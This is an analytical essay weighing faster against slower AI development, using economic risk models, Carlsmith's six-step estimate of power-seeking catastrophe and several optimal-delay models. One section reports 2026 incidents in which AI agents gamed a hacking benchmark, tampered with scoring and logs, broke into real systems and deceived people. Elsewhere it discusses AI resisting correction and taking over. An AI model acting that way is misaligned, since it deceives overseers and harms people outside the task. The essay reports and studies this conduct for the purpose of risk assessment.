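The conclusion that permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain assumes that the hazard rate stays above some fixed level forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner define technology broadly, so that when it stops advancing, nothing else improves either. A real society without new inventions could still sign treaties, guard its laboratories and build refuges. If such work reduced an annual hazard of 0.1% by a hundredth of its level each year, the hazards over all future years would sum to 0.1, giving humanity about a 90% chance of surviving for good. But the improvement would have to continue indefinitely, and it is hard to see how a society could keep finding safety measures for thousands of years without inventing anything.

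Shorter delays have a small effect. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that if technology jumped ahead by ten years today, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of long-term survival would rise from about 65% to a little under 66%.

### When faster progress does not help

The calculation assumes that all technologies speed up together, including the protective ones. Suppose that in the two-level example, the defences depend on international institutions that take 200 years to build however fast science advances. Doubling the pace of science then brings the dangerous level forward by fifty years but does not bring the defences forward. Humanity spends fifty years at an annual risk of 0.1% and 150 years at 0.3%, and its chance of survival falls from 67% to 61%. In a more extreme example, Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that faster technology can make catastrophe certain where survival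 had been possible, when safety improves at a pace that does not depend on technology.

The argument also depends on technology eventually reaching a safe level. If the more dangerous level in the example never ended, humanity would be doomed at any speed. It would do better to stop, because it could expect to last about 1,000 years at today's level but only about 330 at the next one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their basic model gives no reason to expect safety later. Relying on that model alone would mean speeding up technology in the "blind hope" that the trend in risk reverses.

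Finally, the hazard has to come from having a technology rather than from developing it. Moving faster does not let anyone skip the steps of development, so it does not avoid the risk they carry, called transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this risk by making the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard and halves the time, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, so the total risk doubles. If all risk came from taking new steps, complete stagnation would be the safest path.

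The world has both kinds of risk, and a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), looks for the speed that minimises their total. That speed is typically above zero and "may easily be high". According to a passage quoted in *Strategy* (2026), a commentary from the business blog 2PM, it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. *Strategy* concludes that slowing technology down usually makes civilisation more likely to fail.

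Even if stopping is dangerous, the safest pace can be slower than the present one. Suppose background risk is 0.1% a year, new steps add another 0.4% a year at the present pace, and ζ is 2, so that doubling the pace quadruples the yearly risk from new steps. A century's worth of progress at the present pace then carries a total risk of 39%. At half the pace, the same progress takes 200 years, but the total risk falls to 33%. At a quarter of the pace, the risk is 39% again because the background risk lasts for 400 years, and at double the pace it is 57%. In this example, stopping would be fatal in the long run because the background risk would continue indefinitely.

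### Whether AI is a state risk or a transition risk

Supporters of faster AI have taken up Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, calls acceleration the solution to AI risk and compares fast progress to travelling quickly through a dangerous area. The comparison fits nuclear weapons, which are dangerous every year they exist, better than it fits AI. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give building an AI with "unknown but immediate impact" as an example of transition risk.

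*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats frontier AI as dangerous both at each step of development and over time. A company takes a step whenever it trains a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows. The danger over time comes from models already in use, which can act against their developers' intentions and have more opportunities to do so the longer they run. The paper therefore distinguishes slowing down from pausing. A slowdown spreads the same steps over more months, which leaves their danger unchanged and adds to the time spent with imperfect models. A pause removes the danger of new steps while it lasts, but the existing models remain a danger.

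This gives supporters of faster development a reasonable argument against a long period with powerful AI systems that nobody fully controls. The argument is weaker if people can withdraw or restrict those systems, and weaker still if they use the extra time to make the next systems safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models safety research as lowering the hazard of every later system.

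The step to advanced AI probably also becomes more dangerous the faster it is taken. When companies release models quickly, they have less time to test each one before starting on the next, and governments have less time to respond to the test results. That corresponds to a ζ above 1, though nobody has measured it. The problem of unequal schedules applies too, since faster AI development does not automatically speed up the laws and institutions meant to control it.

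So the main danger from AI is mostly a transition risk, and the exposure argument supports faster AI only because of the other dangers that AI might remove. A ten-year delay reduces total risk if it lowers the risk of AI catastrophe by more than the background risk it adds. If h is 0.1% a year, that added risk is at most about one percentage point.

### Whether richer societies buy more safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model gives a reason to expect the hazard to fall. In this model, new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless people act to prevent this. They can reduce the danger by giving up some of the consumption that technology makes possible, for example by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection.

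A poor society gives up little consumption for safety, because extra consumption is very valuable to it. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose if everyone dies. At some point they give up enough consumption for safety that the hazard stops rising and begins to fall. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have looked for the same pattern in pollution. People who expect future growth are also more careful now, because growth makes the future more valuable. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a paper on whether research is worth its dangers, says that models in which societies increasingly put safety ahead of growth seem consistent with the data.

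In the model, the effect is strong enough to give humanity a chance of surviving for good only if γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption stops adding to wellbeing, is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5. Their simulation begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and the hazard peaks around 2050. In the long run, the hazard falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve.

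That safety requires people to give up a growing share of their possible consumption. With the same parameter values, the share they do consume eventually falls by 1.2% a year. After a century of this decline, they would consume only about 30% of what their technology allowed. Their consumption would still grow by 0.8% a year, because technology improves by 2% a year. So the model is an argument for technological progress combined with increasingly strict regulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say explicitly that it is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, and they distance themselves from Andreessen's manifesto on this point.

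In the model, slow growth also looks dangerous, even if it never stops. Under its assumptions, income has to rise more than 32-fold each time the number of years since the start doubles, or people will not be able to afford enough safety spending soon enough to avoid catastrophe. In Jones's formula with a constant number of researchers, income eventually rises by only about 26% with each doubling. The gradual slowdown that economists fear would therefore end in catastrophe too, although it might take many thousands of years. The 32-fold figure depends heavily on γ and on how well safety spending works, so it is better evidence that slow growth can be a problem than of how fast growth must be.

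All of this assumes that governments choose the best policy, but they have reasons not to. Safety from a global catastrophe benefits every country, so each would prefer that others pay for it, and politicians who face an election in a few years gain little from protecting people in the next century. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this figure leaves out most of the real cost, including that of regulation. They accept that bad policy could cancel or reverse their result, but argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting.

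Even a brief failure with AI might do permanent harm. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on economic growth and AI catastrophe, points out that an AI system's values could become fixed before anyone recognises the danger. Society might then never take the precautions that its wealth would have allowed. People learned to control pollution after seeing its effects, but they may not get that chance with a system that can resist correction.

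Good policy could in principle make faster steps safer too, since people take more care when they face more danger at once. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result on this point relies partly on safety measures that can cover additional experiments without extra spending. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases is one such measure, whereas protective equipment has to be bought for each laboratory. AI safety involves both kinds of measure, because developers can share a discovery about how models work, but someone has to test every new model.

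### Whether the dangerous period will end

Thorstad doubts that humanity is in a "time of perils", a period of high existential risk after which the risk falls sharply. People who think existential risk is high usually blame powerful new technology. Future technology will be more powerful still, so by the same reasoning, risk should keep rising. Anyone who expects it to fall needs to explain why, and Thorstad finds the usual explanations too weak. Humanity may become wiser, but nobody has shown that this will happen fast enough to make risk many times smaller. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligent machine or a deliberately spread disease.

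Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments available, but he criticises the version in Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, in which danger comes from consumption. He replies that bioterrorism and rogue AI come from technology, and that consuming less would not remove them. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, a commentary on the draft, defends it on the grounds that ideas in academic papers do no direct damage until somebody uses them, for example to build a dangerous machine.

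The 2024 paper answers much of this criticism, because in its model technology raises the hazard and policy lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say in a footnote that they believe the new model withstands Thorstad's objection. But they still assume that society can always reduce risk without becoming poorer, by putting all the gains from new technology into safety. Thorstad's example of asteroids shows how this assumption could fail. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and Ord, among others, thinks that developing such systems would do more harm than good. If safety technology often carries dangers of its own, more spending might not lower the hazard. The Kuznets curve shows only that risk could fall under good policy.

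Whether a safe period lies ahead affects the case for caution as well as the case for speed. Without one, faster progress cannot lead to safety, and careful AI policy has much less future to protect. Thorstad calculates that if humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, its expected future is worth only four times as much as one century. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth is then worth a tenth of a century. If the danger lasts only two centuries and then drops to 0.1% a century, the same reduction is worth about 16 centuries. If the danger lasts twenty centuries before dropping, the reduction is worth less than half a century.

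Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI could end the danger. Bostrom has suggested that advanced AI could put civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage all the other risks. Supporters of faster AI are counting on something like this, or at least on AI that makes defence much easier than attack. Thorstad's criticism shows that they need to defend this hope, but does not refute it.

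### Reaching the end sooner

Ord raises a different objection in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). If all progress happened one year earlier, people in every future year would enjoy the quality of life that would otherwise have come a year later. Because humanity will end at some point, the value of this change depends on what causes the end.

Suppose all future progress happens a year earlier. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because the Sun burns out, it skips one year at today's quality of life and gains one year at the final, presumably much higher, quality. If progress itself causes the end, for example through the invention of a weapon that nobody can control, the end also comes a year sooner, so humanity loses a year at today's quality and gains nothing. If a year is worth 1 today and will be worth 5 at the end, the change gains 4 in the first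 case and loses 1 in the second. With these numbers, advancing progress is worthwhile on average unless the chance that progress causes the end is above 80%.

Ord complains that supporters of faster progress rarely consider whether it also brings the end closer. They point to centuries of rising living standards, but that record cannot show whether it does. He does not claim that faster progress is bad or say which kind of end is more likely.

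The objection seems to contradict Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who find that a jump forward makes survival more likely, but in their model humanity avoids the risk of the years it skips. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord accepts that avoiding this risk could make faster progress good, even when progress brings all the later risks forward. Skipping a year loses the value of that year and gains the value of the future multiplied by the year's risk. At a risk of 0.1% a year, the jump is worthwhile if the future is worth more than 1,000 years like the present one. If the world never became better or safer, the loss and the gain would cancel exactly.

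Ord also shows that the benefit of moving progress forward by a year does not depend on how long humanity lasts, while the value of reducing extinction risk grows with the length of the future. So for anyone who expects a very long future, getting AI a year sooner matters mainly through its effect on the chance of survival.

If somebody will build advanced AI anyway, building it a year earlier only brings its effects forward by a year. This is true even if, as supporters of AI might answer, it would make all later progress faster, which is much better than a year's head start. Ord makes this point about the timing of inventions that were bound to happen, such as agriculture, which appeared independently in at least five parts of the world.

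This objection applies to having the same future slightly earlier, so it does not count in favour of stagnation. According to Forethought's essay, it does not directly undermine the claim that progress is better than stasis, or that people should protect progress if it is fragile. Someone can accept the objection completely and still think a permanent ban on AI would be a disaster.

### Speeding up only some technologies

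People can speed up some technologies and slow down others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may do more against pandemics than speeding up or slowing down all research. Ord calls this approach differential progress. In the two-level example, if people bring the defences forward by fifty years and delay the dangerous technology by fifty, the defences are ready when the technology arrives. The chance of survival then rises to 86%, compared with 82% when everything moves twice as fast.

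Ord warns that supporters of progress may not want this conclusion. If speeding up all progress would be harmful and speeding up some of it would be good, then speeding up the rest must be more harmful than speeding up all of it. The best policy might be to advance moral and institutional progress while delaying parts of science and technology.

It is also difficult to apply to advanced AI, which would speed up research on pathogens as well as research on vaccines. Developers can block help with dangerous biology, but only on the systems they control. It is easier to speed up protection that does not depend on advanced AI, such as disease monitoring, vaccine production and better protective equipment. That would reduce h during a delay, so the delay would add less risk. If it halved a background risk of 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay would add half a percentage point of risk instead of one.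 It would do much less to reduce the chance that the delay never ends.

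## How large the risk of an AI catastrophe is

A ten-year delay adds at most about one percentage point of background risk, so the case for waiting depends mainly on how large the risk of an AI catastrophe (P) is and how much waiting would reduce it. Published estimates of P range from a few per cent to near certainty. They all rest on judgement, because there are no past arrivals of advanced AI from which to calculate a frequency. The most useful estimates include the reasoning behind them.

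### An estimate in six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is about one kind of catastrophe, in which humanity permanently loses control to AI systems that seek power. Power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal may have a reason to acquire it and to resist correction. Carlsmith focuses on systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best people at something that brings power, such as research, hacking or persuasion.

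Carlsmith splits the path to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Lifland does the same in *My take on What We Owe the Future*, with 2100 as the deadline instead of Carlsmith's 2070.

| Step | Carlsmith, by 2070 | Lifland, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% |
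| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 75% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 35% |

Lifland's values give a 68% chance (0.80 × 0.85) that such systems become possible and that people have strong incentives to build them. Multiplying by 75% for the difficulty of making them safe gives 51%. Including the trillion-dollar failure lowers the probability to 46%, including permanent loss of power lowers it to 37%, and including the last step lowers it to 35%.

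Halving the probability of any one step halves the total, so the steps people disagree about most matter most. The biggest disagreement here is over whether a very damaging failure would grow into a permanent loss of power. Lifland's total would fall from 35% to 17% with Carlsmith's 40% for that step, to 19% with Carlsmith's figure for the difficulty of safety instead, and to 9% with both.

Carlsmith points out that a trillion dollars in damage is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of the defeat of humanity, and he expects people to react to smaller failures first. Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's work, thinks few systems would be strong enough to do that much damage but too weak to defeat humanity. He also expects people to learn less from early failures than Carlsmith does. On the difficulty of safety, Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many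 problems before deployment. Lifland compares humanity to a child who has to hire an adult to run a company and would presumably struggle to tell honest candidates from those who only seem honest.

The method has weaknesses, which Carlsmith discusses. People are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the total. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't get a total above 53% with six steps, but could reach 73% with three. Carlsmith tried a three-step version and still got about 5%, but acknowledged being used to the longer version by then. The method can also miss routes to disaster that skip a step, and Carlsmith's total leaves out catastrophes in which people misuse AI that works as intended. Low-end and high-end values for the steps gave totals of about 1% and 40%. By May 2022, Carlsmith's own estimate had risen to more than 10%.

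### Estimates before 2026

Totals like these allow for the chance that advanced AI does not arrive by the deadline, whereas P assumes that somebody deploys it. Dividing each published figure by its author's estimate of the chance that advanced AI arrives by then gives a rough value for P.

| Estimate | Published risk | Chance of advanced AI | Risk if it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5% by 2070 | 65% | 8% |
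| MacAskill, 2022 | 3% this century | 33% | 9% |
| Samotsvety forecasters, 2022 | 25% by 2100 | 81% | 31% |
| Lifland, 2022 | 35% by 2100 | 80% | 44% |

MacAskill's and Lifland's published estimates of the risk differ by a factor of about twelve, but only by a factor of about five if we assume advanced AI is built. MacAskill's 3% was low mostly because he doubted that advanced AI could be built, so quoting it today as the risk of building advanced AI understates his estimate of that risk.

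Advanced AI now looks very likely to arrive this century, and companies are competing to build AI agents, so the first two steps are close to certain. Setting both to 100% raises the risk of catastrophe to about 10% with Carlsmith's original values for the other steps and about 51% with Lifland's, without assuming any bad news about safety.

Other estimates from the period varied just as widely. Alexander put the risk at about 20% in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who also reviewed Carlsmith's work, put the risk by 2070 at 65%, and Soares put it above 77%. By 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published a book on the subject, both thought disaster was almost certain if anyone built superhuman AI with present methods.

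### Surveys

In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked several versions of a question about human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for every version except the one about humans failing to control advanced AI, which got 10%. Extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered the different versions, but the mismatch suggests that many were giving a rough impression that the risk is small but real.

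Critics cited in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that worrying about distant scenarios distracts people from the discrimination, loss of privacy and harm to workers that AI already causes. They may be right about priorities, but that doesn't affect whether the 5% estimate is too high.

Forecasters disagree even more than researchers do. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and people with strong forecasting records estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Their estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%, even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers and seven answers of exactly zero.

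In a newer survey, from February 2026, organisers asked people attending the Summit on Existential Security, who lead work on existential risk, for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, and the middle half of answers lay between 14% and 50%. The question did not mention AI, so the answers also cover nuclear war and pandemics. People who attend such a summit have usually already decided that the danger is serious. Some of those who answered also thought that losing power might not be a disaster.

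So estimates of 5% are common among people who build AI, and estimates of 25% are common among people who study its dangers. Neither group is obviously the better judge, since the first may have thought little about the question and the second chose their work partly because they thought the risk was high.

### AI systems that broke the rules in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents ran in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings of investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. Within four hours the agents had a method of cheating that worked on every exercise. They then spent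 days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheated answers, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

The exercises encouraged this. They rewarded hacking, and the investigators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken into in the intended way, so many agents could not pass honestly. At least one agent identified the plan as malicious and refused to take part.

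The investigation was also small. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at one week of activity, according to the extract reprinted by beSpacific (2026). OpenAI had already shut down the model responsible for most of the activity, so the investigators could not test how it would have behaved in slightly different conditions.

Models from Anthropic have broken into real systems too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude, the company's AI model, that it was in a simulation, although a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. A search of about 481 million records of Claude's activity found no other cases as serious. But only 9.2 million of those records showed signs of internet access that called for a closer look, so in most of the 481 million Claude probably had no opportunity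 to break into a real system.

The rate was much higher in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. According to Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), an agent in the most serious sequence invented human identities to deceive people.

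Moody objects to calling these agents "rogue" because the word treats software as a person and obscures the real problems. Anthropic at one point told Congress that its own incidents resulted mainly from misconfigured tests rather than misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the company later backed away from this claim, and that Amodei accepted the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached the internet, but a system that is safe only while every barrier works is still a problem.

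The incidents are mainly evidence about Carlsmith's third step. They show that developers using current methods can produce systems that break rules, deceive and cooperate to reach a narrow goal, and that look useful enough to deploy. They are weak evidence about the later steps, because the damage was far less than a trillion dollars and the July agents were apparently pursuing a good score rather than lasting power. If Carlsmith responded by raising the third step to Lifland's 75%, treated the first two steps as certain and left the later ones unchanged, the total would be about 19%.

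The response to the incidents matters for the later steps because Carlsmith's hope depends on people reacting to early failures. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training to improve safety, and that some researchers and industry leaders began to call for slower development. This fits Carlsmith's expectation better than Soares's, but it does not show that the response was large enough.

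### Why present models pose little risk

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to a blogger's guide to the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model would probably have shown up in tests, and that monitoring would probably stop much of the remaining harm. It concedes that abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise that they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

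METR reviewed this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards, and thought its evidence was far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing.

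The reason a model's risk is low matters a great deal for later models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 0.1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe and a 20% chance of being misaligned badly enough to do so. The risk is 0.02%. If its successor has a 50% chance of being able to cause one, and training has not improved, the risk rises to 10%. Now suppose instead that the first model had a 20% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, but good training had reduced its chance of being misaligned to 0.1%. Its risk would also be 0.02%, but the successor's would be only 0.05%.

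METR's review suggests that present models are closer to the first case, and their abilities are growing quickly. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

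Good behaviour in present models is therefore limited evidence about much stronger ones. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks most current language models are fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. Cotra argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system would undermine human control, and that good results on a company's safety tests may only mean that training taught the model to pass them. This uncertainty is consistent with a low P as well as a high one, so the incidents and reviews do not justify replacing Carlsmith's range with near certainty, though they do make a P of 1% or less hard to defend.

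### The part of the risk that delay can remove

The risk of catastrophe is a reason to delay only to the extent that more time for safety work would reduce it. Some of the risk may remain however long people work on safety, so a high P is not by itself a reason to wait.

One way to separate the parts is to ask how hard it might be to make AI safe. Hubinger's post uses a graph by Chris Olah, another AI researcher, that shows people's views as distributions over this difficulty. A simplified version has three cases. If safety is easy, ordinary development succeeds. If it is moderately hard, catastrophe follows unless people get more time. If it is extremely hard, catastrophe follows whenever anyone builds advanced AI. The table compares three imaginary people with different views, for a delay that would prevent catastrophe in half of the moderately hard cases.

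| | Easy | Moderately hard | Extremely hard | P now | P after the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 88% | 10% | 2% | 12% | 7% |
| Worrier | 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Pessimist | 3% | 4% | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The delay of a few years removes five percentage points of risk for the optimist, who thinks AI will probably go well, but only two for the pessimist, who is nearly certain of disaster. The optimist can therefore have a stronger reason to wait.

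The pessimist's numbers are a much better argument for never building advanced AI. In the earlier illustration, a world that never built it scored 60 out of 100 once the risk of stagnation was included, so never building it is the better choice whenever the risk of catastrophe that would remain after any delay is above 40%. This helps explain why Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty with no end date, while Amodei wants a year or two.

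Extra time could also help in the extremely hard case if people used it to discover how hard the problem was and then decided not to build. But they would have to recognise the danger and be able to stop. A delay that binds only careful developers would not reduce the risk from the others.

Few surveys separate the two kinds of risk, but a 2021 survey of people working on long-term AI risk came close. The median answer was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what their deployers intended, and a 20% chance that it would be drastically worse because humanity did too little technical safety research. These answers suggest that people in the field thought much of the risk was avoidable. But a delay is useful only if people do more safety research during it.

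### Whether a future run by AI would be a catastrophe

Carlsmith and Lifland both assign a 95% probability to the last of the six steps, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, so it hardly changes their totals. But someone who rejects this step can accept the other five and still see little reason to delay AI development.

MacAskill treats an AI takeover differently from other threats to humanity because AI systems would "continue civilisation". He points out that a takeover might not kill everyone, and he considers it an open question how good or bad the new civilisation would be. Barnett thinks that AI systems' values could be better than ours. Without evidence about those values, he sees no more reason to delay by default than to accelerate by default, and he adds that delay could entrench worse human values.

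The disagreement over how good an AI-run future would be can change the result. Let v be the value of an AI-run future as a fraction of the value of a good future under human control, and let P be the probability of an AI takeover. The expected loss from a takeover is then P × (1 − v), which becomes a gain if v is above 1. If P is 20%, the expected loss is 20 points when v is zero, 10 points when v is 0.5, and 2 points when v is 0.9. A ten-year delay that halved P would gain 10 points if v is zero but only one point if v is 0.9, and one point of added background risk would cancel that smaller gain.

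Carlsmith doubts that intelligent systems would come to share good values simply because the values are right. A system built to lose at chess does not start trying to win as it becomes more intelligent. Lifland argues that the range of possible goals is very wide, and that pursuing most of them would produce a world of almost no value. Carlsmith briefly mentions other grounds for hope. The AI systems might be conscious and enjoy their existence, or might have partly absorbed human values. These possibilities raise the average value of v above zero, but not close to 1.

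Barnett is right that there is little evidence about the values of future AI systems, but that is a reason to wait if waiting lets people learn more, because they can still hand over power later and may never be able to take it back. Carlsmith accepts that humans have no deep right to rule over AI and that sharing power may eventually be the right choice, but objects to having that choice forced on humanity before it understands what is at stake. Barnett's worry about entrenching human values would be a strong argument against a permanent ban, but a few years of delay seems unlikely to entrench much.

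A takeover could also kill many people without killing everyone. Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive in expectation, and would cause full extinction about a quarter of the time. Lifland thinks that more than 90% of takeovers would cause extinction or something practically as bad. Because the values of future AI are so uncertain, Barnett prefers to judge the timing of AI by its effect on people now living, which he thinks favours acceleration. By that standard, the deaths in a takeover count in full, and the quality of the civilisation that followed would not offset them.

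## How much safety extra time buys

Delay reduces total risk only while advanced AI is becoming safer faster than other dangers accumulate. In 2021 Damon Binder published what Bostrom describes as a minimalist model of this trade-off. The model gives a simple rule for when to stop waiting, but the answer depends heavily on the rate of safety progress (λ), which nobody has measured.

### When to stop waiting

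In Binder's model, humanity succeeds if it survives until somebody launches advanced AI and the launch then goes well. The chance of surviving t years of background risk is e^(−ht), and the chance that the launch goes well is 1 − P. The overall chance of success is therefore

e^(−ht) × (1 − P)

P falls by the proportion λ each year, so differentiating this expression shows how fast the chance of success changes as people wait:

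e^(−ht) × [λP − h × (1 − P)]

The first term in the brackets is the gain from waiting, because safety work removes AI risk at a rate of λP a year. The second is the loss. A background catastrophe happens at a rate of h a year, but it destroys a future that had only a 1 − P chance of going well anyway. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain is larger, and the best time to launch is when the two are equal:

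λP ÷ (1 − P) = h

Solving for P shows that people should launch once AI risk has fallen to h ÷ (h + λ), where h is the yearly background risk and λ is the rate at which safety work lowers AI risk. If safety work lowers AI risk by 10% a year, this threshold is about 1% when background risk is 0.1% a year and about 9% when background risk is 1% a year.

The higher figure may describe how some governments would choose. A government that fears destruction in a war may count its own end as a catastrophe even if humanity would survive, so its h is larger than humanity's. It would then launch at nine times the risk that is best for everyone.

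The next table applies the rule to an AI risk that starts at 20%.

| Yearly fall in AI risk (λ) | Best delay if h is 0.1% | AI risk at launch | Best delay if h is 1% | AI risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 20% | None | 20% |
| 1% | 79 years | 9% | None | 20% |
| 10% | 29 years | 0.9% | 7.9 years | 8.7% |
| 50% | 7.1 years | 0.1% | 3.8 years | 1.4% |
| 90% | 2.7 years | 0.04% | 1.7 years | 0.4% |

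Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is very slow, waiting adds more background risk than the AI risk it removes. If progress is very fast, almost all the AI risk is soon gone, so further waiting has little benefit. The longest delays are justified at intermediate speeds, where safety work is fast enough to be worth waiting for but takes decades to finish. An early launch is much more dangerous when progress is very slow than when it is very fast.

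Bostrom finds the same pattern in a model where the downside of waiting is that about 2.5% of the people now alive die each year. If the initial risk is 80%, the best delay is zero when safety improves by 0.1% a year, about 14 years when it improves by 1% or 10%, and under two years when it improves by 90%.

Binder's rule implies that if safety never improves, people should launch at once even if P is 99%, because some other catastrophe will eventually happen and a 1% chance of success is better than none. This follows only because the model gives no value to life before the launch. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity could expect to last about a thousand years without advanced AI, and most people would not give up those years for a 1% chance of something better. The rule is more useful for choosing between launching now and launching somewhat later.

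The hardening risk makes waiting worse in much the same way as h does, in proportion to the value lasting stagnation would destroy.

### Safety work before and after the system exists

A constant λ is convenient but unrealistic. Bostrom argues that safety research goes at a different speed once developers have a system capable enough to count as advanced AI. Until then, researchers can study weaker systems and develop theories, but they don't know how the advanced system will work. Progress is moderate, perhaps 5% or 10% a year.

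Once the system exists, researchers can examine it directly, run it in closed environments, raise its abilities slowly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects safety to improve rapidly at first, then more slowly as people solve the easier problems. The table follows one of his schedules for a system whose risk is 20% when it becomes available.

| Time after the system becomes available | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end of the period | Average risk removed per year |
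|---|---|---|---|
| First 0.3 years | 70% | 13.9% | 20 points |
| Next year | 25% | 10.5% | 3.5 points |
| Next 5 years | 5% | 8.1% | 0.5 points |
| Next 10 years | 2% | 6.6% | 0.15 points |

Under this schedule, the first year of a pause that starts once the system exists removes 43% of the risk. A one-year pause before then removes 5% if safety improves by 5% a year, so an early pause would have to last about eleven years to achieve as much. Pausing too early may also make people less willing to pause again.

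This favours a late pause, but it does not by itself show that the pause should be short. Under Binder's rule, if the background risk is 1% a year, the best time to launch is after 1.3 years, when the second period ends. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the best time is after about 33 years, when the AI risk has fallen to 4.7%. Most of the benefit of that longer wait still comes early, since the first 1.3 years raise the chance of success from 80% to about 89% and the other 32 years raise it only to 92%.

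Bostrom usually arrives at pauses of months or a few years because his model counts the deaths of people now alive and discounts later benefits. The same assumptions lead him to advise being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing before launch. In one scenario, the system is five years away and launching it today would carry a 20% risk. Bostrom finds that the best plan would be to get the system immediately, if that were possible, and then wait 1.3 years, which would still put the launch 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

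Someone who cared only about humanity's survival would reject that plan if h were 0.1%. Skipping the five years would avoid about half a percentage point of background risk, but it would also lose five years of safety work that would have lowered the risk at launch from 10.5% to 8.1%. So the argument for a late pause is fairly robust, but the argument for hurrying towards it depends on how much weight people give to deaths from ordinary causes.

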